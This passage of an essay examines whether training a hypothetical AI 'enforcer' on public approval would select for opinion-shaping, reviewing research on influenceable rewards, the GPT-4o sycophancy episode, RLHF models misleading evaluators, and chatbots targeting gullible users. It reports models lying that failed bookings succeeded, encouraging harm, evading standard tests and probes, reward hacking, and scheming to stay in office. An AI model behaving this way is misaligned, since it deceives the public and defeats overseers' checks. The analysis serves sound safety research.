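Accuracy alone might make a recommender change its audience more, so the researchers compared recommenders of equal accuracy. Those under the outer loop caused larger shifts than the others when accuracy was above 60 per cent, and smaller shifts when it was below. The researchers interpret this to mean that only fairly strong learners can pick up the incentive that the outer loop reveals. If something similar held for enforcers, developers could test an early, weaker version, find no sign of opinion-shaping, and wrongly conclude that its successors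 would not shape opinion either.

The simulation tests whether the outer loop makes a recommender change its audience faster or more. It cannot show that recommenders change real audiences, since the researchers built that effect in. The results also depended on starting with an evenly mixed audience, and on the mix of users changing faster than their interests. They are therefore better evidence that a recommender can select an agreeable audience than that it can persuade one. Unlike a news service, which can lose its difficult readers, an enforcer keeps its whole public, although critics can stop answering surveys.

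Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping. They gave each learner its own copy of the environment, then rotated the learners through the copies so that none stayed long enough to benefit from its own cooperation. A learner that cooperated improved the next round for whichever learner arrived after it, which raised a competitor's score and so lowered the cooperator's rank. Cooperation fell almost to the level seen without an outer loop, though it still reached 20 per cent at times with only ten learners and an interval of one step. Among the Q-learners, swapping prevented cooperation from ever becoming the usual choice.

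In the news simulation, context swapping had no clear effect on how far or how fast the audience changed under PBT. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* suggests that the method was unsuited to the task. As the audiences drift apart, a recommender that has learned to serve one of them is moved to another with different tastes, where what it learned no longer applies. Rotating enforcers between countries could have the same problem, because a report that people find clear and reassuring in one country might seem unclear or worrying in the next.

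### When influence changes the judge

In the prisoner's dilemma, the rule that converted actions into rewards never changed. An enforcer that depends on approval may also change the standard by which people judge it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this situation formally by adding a cognitive state, $\theta$, to the standard model of reinforcement learning. The cognitive state is whatever in a person affects how they evaluate the system, including their beliefs, preferences and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the system's actions can move a person from one state to another.

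Most methods that learn from live feedback then aim, in effect, at the largest value of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, and $H$ is the horizon, the number of steps that count. The subscript $\theta_t$ is the important part. It means that the person judges each step with the opinions they hold at that step, including any that the system gave them.

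The paper's main example is Bob, who uses a recommender that can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state he dislikes conspiracy theories. Once he has seen one he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and he remains one for as long as the recommender keeps supplying them. These are the rewards:

| Bob's current state | Show conspiracies | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | −100 | 10 |
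| Influenced | 100 | −100 |

Showing Bob conspiracies at every step gives a reward of −100 at the first step and 100 at each later one, for a total of $100H - 200$ over $H$ steps. Doing nothing gives $10H$. The totals are −100 and 10 with a horizon of one step, and 0 and 20 with two, so the recommender does better by leaving Bob alone. With three steps they are 100 and 30, and converting him becomes the best policy. If the steps went on indefinitely and training discounted later rewards by a factor of $\gamma$ per step, converting him would be better for any $\gamma$ above 0.55. The natural Bob objects at every step, but the total includes only his objection at the first.

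Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a deterministic world with two reward functions and an irreversible change of mind. If the best average reward per step is higher after the change than without it, every optimal policy causes the change once the horizon is long enough. This is because changing someone's mind lowers reward only once, while the benefit continues to accumulate. For an enforcer with a mandate of decades, even a campaign to change what people want that lost a lot of approval at first could be worthwhile.

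Bob's case supports the argument for myopia, since a recommender with a horizon of one step has no incentive to turn him into a conspiracy theorist. But if he is already one when he starts using it, showing him another conspiracy theory earns 100 and stopping loses 100, so the recommender keeps him as he is. A myopic enforcer might behave similarly in a plague scare. It would have no incentive to start the scare if alarming people lowered its approval at first, but if people were already frightened and liked hearing that their fears were justified, it would have an incentive to keep telling them so.

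One could change whose opinions count. If the natural Bob judged every step, the recommender would leave him alone. But if it had learned its reward function from the converted Bob, it would try to keep him converted, even if he later began to change his mind. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each either permits influence people may not want or makes the system so cautious that it often does nothing. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes instead that people's higher-level preferences determine which policies a system may use. Somebody would still have to decide whose higher-level preferences to use for an enforcer, and when to ask about them.

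### What a longer horizon does

Researchers had disagreed about whether shorter or longer horizons lead to more influence. Carroll and colleagues reconcile the two views by showing that lengthening the horizon can increase influence in some ways and reduce it in others.

A longer training horizon lets an enforcer learn more kinds of influence. If changing an opinion takes ten steps, an enforcer trained over only five cannot learn to do it. An enforcer trained on one report at a time could learn to mislead that report's readers, but not to carry out a five-year plan for making surveillance popular.

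A longer horizon can also make an existing kind of influence worthwhile, as it did with Bob, because later rewards have time to outweigh the initial loss. Short horizons help in both respects.

Short horizons do harm by encouraging clickbait. A misleading headline gets a click immediately, so even a recommender with a horizon of one step is rewarded for showing it. Readers then become disillusioned and click less. Only a longer horizon accounts for that loss, which is partly why YouTube explored longer horizons. The annex could work in the same way. It wins approval at first, but if journalists later reveal what it contained, people may distrust the next ten reports, and myopic training would not account for that distrust.

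A longer horizon with a fixed end only postpones the problem. In the clickbait example, the best policy is to show ordinary news until the last step and then switch to clickbait, when losing trust can no longer reduce later reward. Training that counted approval of an enforcer only up to the next renewal vote would similarly favour being candid early in the term and evasive just before the vote.

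A longer horizon doesn't help either if the reward doesn't reflect the damage. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) compares training on single replies with training on whole conversations with a simulated user. The model learned to exploit the reward model in both cases, sometimes with the same tricks, such as asking several questions at once. During training on whole conversations, its reward kept rising while its performance on a separate evaluation first improved and then declined. The reward model did not give lower scores for the bad habits, so the longer horizon included no delayed penalty for them.

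No single horizon is safe in general, because the same influence can earn less than doing nothing, then more, then less again as the horizon grows. In one of the paper's constructed examples, doing nothing earns 1 per step. Influence earns −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on down into negative numbers. Over five steps, influence earns 4 and doing nothing earns 5. Over six steps, influence leads by 10 to 6, and it stays ahead until the sixteenth step, when the totals are 15 and 16. Developers who tested this system with horizons of five and twenty steps would find no incentive to influence at either, and might wrongly conclude that ten was safe too.

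### Would renewal act as an outer loop?

A yearly vote on an enforcer resembles the outer loop in the experiments, so votes could plausibly restore an incentive that myopic training had hidden. But nobody has tested this on an enforcer, and apparently nobody has repeated the original experiments with a language model. The toy experiments also had several features that a yearly vote may lack.

Those experiments had many learners at once, whereas a single enforcer in office has no rivals. The outer loop also made exact copies of the winning learners, including everything they had learned, but a vote doesn't guarantee that an enforcer's successor will be such a copy.

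The experiments also gave each learner its own world, so its earlier behaviour affected the conditions it faced later. Several versions of an enforcer working in one country would instead share a public. If one version's bulletins made people more grateful for enforcement in general, approval would rise for its competitors too, and it would gain no advantage in the ranking. Context swapping deliberately removes the advantage in roughly the same way. Trials in separate countries would restore it, because each version would face a public that it had helped to form. A vote on one enforcer against a fixed threshold would also restore it, because no competitor would share the benefit.

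The effect also depends on how often the enforcer is trained compared with how often it is selected. In the dilemma, short-sighted training constantly pushed learners back towards defection, and the outer loop overcame this only when it acted often on a large population. An enforcer trained on daily ratings between yearly votes would get hundreds of updates per vote, so training might remove a habit that pays off slowly before any vote could reward it. If the developers stopped training when they installed the enforcer, renewal would be the only remaining pressure, but it would be weak because there would be perhaps a few dozen votes in a human lifetime.

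An outer loop can act on a single line of systems rather than a population of competing ones. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) studied one such line of language models in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*. They gave a small model 1,000 planning puzzles in each of three domains and trained each new generation only on the correct solutions. If several generations had solved a puzzle, they kept the shortest plan. After five generations, the number of puzzles solved had roughly tripled in two of the domains and quintupled in the third. They also proved that training only on accepted answers is a special case of reinforcement learning, in which an accepted answer earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0, even though nobody has written down a reward.

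The experiment is meant to model what happens when people publish the chatbot answers they like and developers train later chatbots on text from the web. An enforcer's reports could go through the same process. If newspapers reprinted its most reassuring reports and its successor trained on those newspapers, readers' tastes would act as a reward that no developer had chosen or perhaps even noticed. This would not require rival enforcers, because one system's many reports would provide the variation. However, the experiment used puzzles with checkable answers, and its filter judged each answer separately. It therefore shows how unplanned selection can change a model, but not that such selection favours influence that is rewarded only later.

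Long-term effects can also enter myopic training more directly, through the score itself. Suppose the developers reward each report immediately with a prediction of how the next renewal vote will go. No action gets credit for later rewards, so the training is formally myopic, but the prediction depends on what the enforcer will do before the vote. Carroll and colleagues discuss a similar arrangement at YouTube, where in 2016 the recommender chose each video for its predicted effect on how long the user would keep watching. They argue that repeated retraining makes such a system far-sighted. In each round, the predictor learns from data on how well the current policy does in the long run, and choosing the actions with the highest predictions then improves the policy. If the predictions are accurate and the environment is stable, the process converges on the policy that long-horizon reinforcement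 learning would find.

Public opinion shifts, and predictions of a distant vote would be poor, so an enforcer might never get close to that policy. But this route doesn't require a population or repeated replacement, and developers could take it by accident. It seems more likely than yearly votes alone to give a short-sighted enforcer far-sighted habits.

Repeated retraining does not necessarily lead to runaway influence. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses models whose predictions affect the outcomes they predict. A video service, for example, gives more prominence to videos that it expects people to watch, and people then watch them more. For an enforcer, let $f_t$ be the approval that a model predicts in round $t$ for each kind of report, and suppose that operators promote the reports with the highest predictions. Retraining on the resulting approval gives

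$$f_{t+1} = \frac{\alpha f^* + \beta f_t}{1+\delta}$$

Here $f^*$ is the part of approval that does not depend on the model, such as the quality of the reports, and $\alpha$ is its strength. The strength of the model's own influence is $\beta$, and $\delta$ is a penalty that shrinks the predictions towards zero. If $\beta$ is positive and smaller than $1 + \delta$, the predictions converge to a multiple of $f^*$. With $\beta = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.5$, their distance from that multiple shrinks by 40 per cent in each round, so less than 8 per cent of it remains after five rounds. An accidental early preference for annexes would fade, even if the model's influence were much stronger than the effect of quality.

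This holds when the model's influence is equally strong for every kind of report. Hardt also shows that when it varies, the predictions still settle, but no longer in proportion to quality. Suppose alarming and calm reports are equally good, with $\alpha f^* = 0.2$ for both, but promotion affects alarming ones more, with $\beta = 0.9$ against 0.3. If $\delta$ is again 0.5, the predictions settle at about 0.33 for alarming reports and 0.17 for calm ones. An operator who trusted the predictions would publish the alarming reports, even though each round of retraining only fitted the model to the latest approval figures.

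## What has training on approval done to language models?

Developers have trained language models on human approval for years, and the resulting habits range from flattery to lying. Flattery is a form of pandering, and it would matter more for an enforcer if it also changed people, or if training went on to favour answers that mislead them. Researchers have found both effects, though mostly with small models and often with simulated audiences.

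### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, and began withdrawing it three days later. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including signals for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In its early assessment, OpenAI said the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

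User approval also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the new version. In an A/B test, the company gave the model to a small number of users and compared their ratings and habits with those of other users. The trial users liked the model, and it did well on the standard tests, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. A few expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well. An enforcer's developers could make the same mistake if they trained it on ratings and then let a trial audience choose between versions.

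It is hard to know how much the thumbs-up data contributed, because the update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and more recent data, and OpenAI's account gives no experiment that separates these causes. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. This resembles the clickbait problem, in which optimizing for short-term results leaves out a later loss of trust.

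User feedback also helped to end the episode. OpenAI monitored the feedback for two days after the release, rewrote the model's standing instructions on the Sunday night and started restoring the old version on the Monday. Good ratings in a small trial had not guaranteed that people would be satisfied with the model in general use. The same could happen with an enforcer whose reports score well one at a time. OpenAI could restore the previous version in about a day, but an enforcer built to resist unauthorised changes might take much longer to correct.

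*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes RLUF, a 2025 method that trains language models on live users' reactions, using a reward model that predicts whether a user will react positively. The method improved results in live use but also created pressure towards reward hacking, where a model gets high scores without doing what its developers wanted.

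### Agreement that changes people

OpenAI's account doesn't establish whether the flattered users changed their minds. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested how agreeable advice affected 2,405 people in the United States (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, 2026). Two of their three experiments, with 1,604 participants, had already appeared in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint.

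The researchers first measured how often 11 widely used models take the user's side. They collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. In every post they chose, the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of them.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined having written such a post and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight turns with a chatbot that the researchers had made either agreeable or critical. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they felt in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

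People who received agreement felt more strongly that they were right, by 2.04 and 1.53 points in the imagined conflicts and 1.04 in the real ones. They were also less willing to repair the relationship, by 1.45, 1.03 and 0.49 points. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 per cent of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read agreement.

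Participants also rated the agreeable replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to return to it with similar questions. The replies that changed people's beliefs were therefore also the ones they rated higher. If developers trained on those ratings, replies that harden people's opinions of themselves would become more common.

It's less clear that chatbots get higher ratings because they change people's minds. People might enjoy being told they are right, and separately become more convinced. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found some evidence for this in three experiments on political topics with 3,285 participants. Short conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, mainly because the chatbots presented facts from only one side.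 But people enjoyed the conversations mainly because the chatbots validated them.

A trait can spread because it is linked to another trait that selection favours, which biologists call hitchhiking. An enforcer's one-sided reports could spread in a similar way. If training favoured a reassuring tone, and reassuring reports also tended to omit awkward facts, the omissions would become more common even if they won no approval themselves. Strictly, this would be pandering with a side effect on opinion, but the public would be just as misinformed.

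Trust is different because it is an opinion about the model itself, so gaining it probably does affect later ratings. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, people also saw chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and chatbots that disagreed with them as highly biased. An enforcer that agreed with people might therefore gain a reputation for fairness, and people would then be more likely to believe its next report.

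Neither study trained a model on approval. Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy* explains that Rathje and colleagues prompted one chatbot to validate people's views and another to challenge them, and gave a third no such prompt. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, so their figures combine the effect of agreement with the opposite effect of criticism. They also measured people's intentions after a single conversation, and those intentions may fade.

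A further difficulty in applying this to an enforcer is that the public would be judging the enforcer itself. A chatbot can get good ratings from both supporters and opponents of gun control by agreeing with each user. But if an enforcer told critics of the laboratory raid that their anger was justified, they might like the message and become surer that the enforcer should go. It could gain approval by agreeing with its supporters, but to gain approval from its critics it would probably have to change their minds.

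Evidence from ordinary use agrees with the experiments. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgements or lead the user to act against their values. The assistant might distort beliefs, for example, by confirming a user's elaborate theory of persecution. The most common severe cases involved distorted beliefs, and these made up fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

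In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of these harms got a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation. In Price's equation, this means the slope is positive among real users. The data can't establish that the harmful answers caused the approval, since people who confide in a chatbot may give more generous ratings anyway. The researchers usually couldn't see whether a user's beliefs had changed, although a few users did act on conspiracy theories that the assistant had endorsed.

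Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It still sometimes gave a higher score to the answer with more potential for these harms, so asking raters to value honesty would not reliably remove the pressure.

### Messages that win an audience

An enforcer would have to address a public, whereas a chatbot usually talks to one person at a time. The closest experiment is *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), which trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches from real product descriptions, campaign statements from real candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles.

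A model wrote two versions of each item, and 20 simulated audience members each commented on them and chose one. GPT-4o-mini played all 20, each with a different personality. One training method taught the model to produce the version that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it. The other also taught it to predict the audience's comments. The models had instructions to stay truthful.

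El and Zou then had the trained models compete against the originals and used GPT-4o to flag harmful messages. A model that had gained nothing from training would win 50 per cent of its contests. These are the results for each model and method:

| Task | Model and training | Contests won (%) | Messages flagged, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen, choices | 50.08 | Misrepresentation 0.91 → 1.43 |
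| Sales | Qwen, choices and comments | 50.52 | Misrepresentation 0.91 → 1.27 |
| Sales | Llama, choices | 56.26 | Misrepresentation 2.28 → 2.41 |
| Sales | Llama, choices and comments | 55.93 | Misrepresentation 2.28 → 2.60 |
| Elections | Qwen, choices | 52.41 | Disinformation 5.70 → 6.97; populism 26.69 → 30.01 |
| Elections | Qwen, choices and comments | 53.04 | Disinformation 5.70 → 7.23; populism 26.69 → 29.87 |
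| Elections | Llama, choices | 54.16 | Disinformation 5.08 → 6.41; populism 23.02 → 24.45 |
| Elections | Llama, choices and comments | 54.87 | Disinformation 5.08 → 6.41; populism 23.02 → 24.97 |
| Social media | Qwen, choices | 55.44 | Disinformation 1.66 → 3.97; unsafe encouragement 1.60 → 1.69 |
| Social media | Qwen, choices and comments | 57.51 | Disinformation 1.66 → 4.79; unsafe encouragement 1.60 → 1.86 |
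| Social media | Llama, choices | 52.82 | Disinformation 7.78 → 6.64; unsafe encouragement 0.98 → 1.24 |
| Social media | Llama, choices and comments | 52.43 | Disinformation 7.78 → 5.53; unsafe encouragement 0.98 → 1.37 |

Harmful messages became more common in 18 of the 20 comparisons. Both exceptions involved Llama on social media, where disinformation fell although the model won more contests.

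The trade-off looks worse in the paper's abstract than in its table. The abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different versions of Llama. The version that gained 6.3 points misrepresented products in 2.41 per cent of its pitches, up from 2.28 per cent, a relative rise of 5.7 per cent. The abstract's election figures also mix models, combining Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation and populism. Its social media figures all come from one model, whose disinformation nearly tripled.

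Most of the extra approval can't have come from the flagged messages. Even if every misleading pitch by that version of Llama had turned a certain defeat into a win, those pitches would explain at most 2.4 of the 6.3 points. The rest presumably came from clearer or livelier writing. After training on choices, Qwen misrepresented products over 50% more often but gained almost no approval. The tables compare the trained models only with the originals, so part of the change may come from further training of any kind. A model trained on randomly chosen versions would have been a useful control.

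Training an enforcer on approval could have similarly mixed effects. It might improve the enforcer's reports in mostly harmless ways but also make a few more of them misleading, and the rise in approval would look to developers like the result of better writing.

El and Zou did not measure what the audience came to believe, so it is uncertain how far these messages shaped opinion. One pitch said that a watch case was made of silicone, although the product description mentioned no silicone. That claim could give a buyer a false belief that helped to sell the case. Some of the populist statements may instead have pandered to resentments that voters already had. Some of the disinformation was slight, such as a post that gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article said at least 78.

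The improvement in sales carried over to real people. Participants compared pitches by the Llama model that had trained on comments with pitches by the original, and preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 per cent, close to the simulated audience's 55.9 per cent. But the test measured only whether people preferred the pitches, and El and Zou ran no such test for elections or social media.

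### Wrong answers that convince people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured what real people believed. They trained small models by ordinary RLHF on two tasks. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, a general one based on the public's preferences between chatbots and one based on people's judgements of answers to this kind of question. For the programs, they imitated how people check code by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests.

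Afterwards, 35 people with experience of reading and answering questions judged the answers, and 10 students with programming experience judged the programs. They had three minutes for an answer and ten for a program, and earned more money for correct judgements. They didn't know which outputs came from a model that had been through RLHF. The table gives the change in how often they approved an output, how often they were mistaken, and how often they accepted one that was wrong:

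| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Mistaken judgements (%) | Wrong outputs accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Programs | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

The outputs themselves were barely more correct than before. People approved them more often mainly because the wrong ones had become more convincing.

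The trained models supported wrong answers with invented quotations and statistics, and with arguments that no longer contradicted themselves. Their incorrect programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 27 per cent of the full set, compared with 58 per cent for the original model's program.

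This is the clearest case of opinion-shaping in these experiments. The evaluators had stated no view for the model to agree with, so it wasn't pandering. Approving an answer meant believing it, so the change of belief earned the approval, which the studies of agreeable advice had left uncertain. The developers used a standard method and didn't instruct the model to mislead.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning itself caused the problem. When they rewarded the models for being correct, the models improved at the tasks, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. The problem therefore probably came from the reward's flawed imitation of human judgement. This is encouraging for the parts of an enforcer's work that someone else can check, such as whether the hospital lost power, but less so for claims that only the enforcer can verify, such as how close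 the laboratory was to finishing its virus.

This problem may also be hard to detect. Earlier researchers had built a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, that could identify almost perfectly when a model with a deliberately planted flaw was writing bad code. The probe did little better than guessing on the models that had learned to mislead through RLHF. Perhaps those models had no internal sign of deception to find, as one would expect if they had merely picked up habits that people find convincing. The probe may also have failed for a more ordinary reason, such as a difference in the kind of text.

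The evaluators worked quickly and might have done better with more time. But they had the passage or program in front of them and a financial reason to judge correctly, while people reading an enforcer's report would often have neither.

### Learning whom to manipulate

The model in that study had no information about its individual evaluators, but a chatbot trained on its own users' ratings can learn something about each user. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied how such a chatbot uses that information in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

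The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on those ratings, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising. They used four settings.

Two of the settings produced extreme pandering. When users' political questions revealed their opinions, the model learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion. In conversations resembling therapy, users said they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and liked being encouraged, so the model learned to encourage them.

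In the other two settings, the model learned to change what users believed or did. In one, it booked tickets with a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating if the model admitted it, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In the other, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead. The simulation then gave these users a pleasant experience, which raised their ratings later in the conversation. Williams and colleagues admit that this was unrealistic, so the result shows that training can find such a reward when one exists, but not how often one would exist in real life.

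The original model had rarely behaved in any of these ways, apart from giving some bad advice about harmful actions. A few rounds of training still made the behaviour common, so selection can evidently build on very little initial variation. An enforcer that seems candid at first could therefore become evasive if training on ratings continues.

Users in the therapy setting would probably not all reward harmful encouragement, so the researchers repeated the experiment with only 2 per cent of users rewarding it. Short background descriptions hinted that these users were gullible or relied heavily on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that 2 per cent and gave the other 98 per cent appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions never mentioned gullibility, since other details also distinguished the two groups.

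An average would hide this behaviour almost completely. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity on their models, and even the worst often scored about the same as before training. When only 2 per cent of users were exploitable, the difference from the original model disappeared. An enforcer that sent people individual messages could likewise mislead a few receptive readers while inspectors sampling its messages at random saw nothing wrong. It might also know its readers unusually well, because it would have to watch the world closely to do its job.

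One of the two remedies the researchers tried was to mix in ordinary safety training. This changed the harmful behaviour little, even when it made up three quarters of the data. It improved the models' scores on the standard tests, though, so a developer might have thought it had worked.

The other was to have a second model, GPT-4o-mini, veto harmful conversations before training. This helped in some settings, but none of the four versions tested was clearly best. In the booking task, the veto stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. The model then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is harder to recognise as manipulation, because a good travel agent might ask the same thing. Removing false statements from an enforcer's reports could similarly leave selective or discouraging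 statements as the best way to win approval.

These conversations all lasted one or two turns. Myopic training would therefore not have prevented the therapy or political results, which needed only one turn, and a successful lie about a booking was also rewarded immediately. The researchers tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and the models were not noticeably more harmful. The experiments are good evidence that approval can select for quick forms of influence, but they provide no evidence that it produces long campaigns. The results were similar for larger models from another family, Gemma-2, up to 27 billion parameters.

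### When the model can't tell people apart

A public report is the same for every reader, so it can't reassure only the people who want reassurance. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examined what training does in that kind of situation. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the emotional reactions of simulated users, some of whom secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and varied the share of these users from 0 to 50 per cent.

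Then they gave the trained models 1,000 posts from the Reddit forum about quarrels, half of them by people the forum had judged at fault. The original model told 34 per cent of the people at fault that they were not in the wrong, without mentioning any fault. Training with no validation-seekers barely changed this figure. Each increase of 10 percentage points in the share of validation-seekers raised it by about 3 to 4 points.

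The models had not lost the ability to tell who was at fault. Zhang and colleagues separated ability from leniency with two measures from signal-detection theory:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

$H$ is the share of blameless authors the model endorses, and $F$ is the share of at-fault authors it endorses. The function $z$ turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that $z(0.5) = 0$. A higher $d'$ means the model treats the two groups more differently, and a lower $c$ means that it endorses people more readily.

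The original model endorsed 61 per cent of blameless authors and 34 per cent of at-fault ones, which gives a $d'$ of about 0.69 and a $c$ of about 0.07. If training raised the at-fault figure to 50 per cent without changing $d'$, the blameless figure would rise to about 75 per cent and $c$ would fall to −0.35. The experiment produced roughly this pattern. Adding 50 percentage points to the share of validation-seekers lowered $c$ by 0.46 and slightly raised $d'$.

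Asking for honesty helped little. When posts ended with a request to say directly if the author was in the wrong, endorsement of at-fault authors still rose by 11 points, compared with 13 without the request. If an enforcer learned from a public in which a quarter of people wanted reassurance, its reports might similarly become more reassuring for everyone, including readers who wanted only the facts. Inspectors might miss this change if they tested only whether the enforcer could still tell a good raid from a bad one.

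When the researchers told the model during training what each user wanted, its behaviour came much closer to the targeting that Williams and colleagues found. It endorsed the validation-seekers at least 96 per cent of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with most others. So the form of the problem may depend on whether an enforcer issues one report for everyone, which would encourage general leniency, or sends private messages, which would let it be selective.

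These models were pandering, but their replies were the kind that made people surer of themselves in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. Zhang and colleagues also found that standard tests of sycophancy and empathy mostly failed to detect the change. They then compared six publicly released models, trained elsewhere to be empathetic, with the models they were built from. Five were more likely than their originals to endorse authors who were at fault and had asked for honesty, though those models also differed from their originals in other ways.

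### Current models and a whole institution

Most of the models in these training experiments had 7 or 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026 probably have. A more capable model might be better at finding ways to please people, or its other training might do more to prevent it from doing so.

*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, some of them recent, on a related kind of manipulation. A company secretly instructed its chat assistant to promote an option the model would not otherwise recommend. In one case, an airline customer who was short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The assistant recommended the refund 20 times out of 20 without the instruction, but when given it, cited the customer's tight finances as a reason to take the voucher.

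Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the company's option, and 12 used the customer's distress or lack of money to do it. Google's Gemini models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, followed an open version of the instruction in about 87 to 91 per cent of replies. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol promoted the option in about 2 per cent or less. The models were told to promote the option, so the experiment did not directly test what approval would teach them. It suggests that some recent models will readily exploit what people reveal about themselves, and that models of similar age can differ widely.

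Counting manipulative messages also doesn't measure how much they change people. Jiang and colleagues cite a study of 10,101 participants in which a model's tendency to manipulate did not reliably predict its success. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures tendency and success separately, in experiments on public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India. An enforcer that produced few misleading reports could still have a large effect on opinion.

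In all the training experiments, each approval rating covered a single message or conversation and could change the model. Nobody has tested what happens when a public judges a system on its whole record and decides whether to keep it. The nearest case is OpenAI's A/B test, where users tried a complete version of GPT-4o, but they were judging a product they had used themselves. Most people would never deal with an enforcer directly. When they voted after the laboratory raid, they might have read the enforcer's report, but they could also have heard from journalists, rival politicians and the families of the four patients.

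## Would the enforcer come to want approval?

Selection acts on behaviour, and different motives can produce the same behaviour. One version of the enforcer might put hospital deaths in an annex out of habit. Another might do it because it wants a good survey score, or because it has plans of its own and must stay in office to carry them out. "Wanting" an outcome here means only that a system chooses actions because it expects them to lead to that outcome, and would choose differently if it expected otherwise.

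### Habits, fitness-seekers and schemers

*Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sorts motives by their place in a chain of causes. For the enforcer, the chain might start with the wording of a report, which affects what readers believe. Their beliefs affect the survey score, and the score affects whether this version of the enforcer stays in use. If it does, it can use its power for other things.

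A kludge is a set of motives that together happen to earn a high score. Each motive is aimed at something early in the causal chain, such as sounding calm or keeping casualties off the first page. A fitness-seeker wants to stay in use for its own sake, or wants something just before that in the chain, such as the score. A schemer wants something that comes after staying in use, perhaps a world arranged to its liking, and seeks approval only as a means to it.

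In training, all three can write the same report. The kludge uses annexes out of habit, the fitness-seeker expects the annex to raise its score, and the schemer expects a low score to end its plans. They earn the same reward, so selection doesn't favour one motive over another. In the terms of Price's equation, motive and fitness don't covary. An enforcer that cared only about keeping the peace and telling the truth would do worse than any of them whenever being candid lowered its approval.

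Which motive develops must therefore depend on something other than behaviour, and Redwood Research suggests two considerations. The first is simplicity. An enforcer that writes reports, gives interviews and negotiates with governments could follow one rule, "do what wins approval", in all its work. Training on every task would strengthen that rule, but only training on reports would strengthen a habit of using annexes. Simplicity therefore favours fitness-seekers and schemers over kludges.

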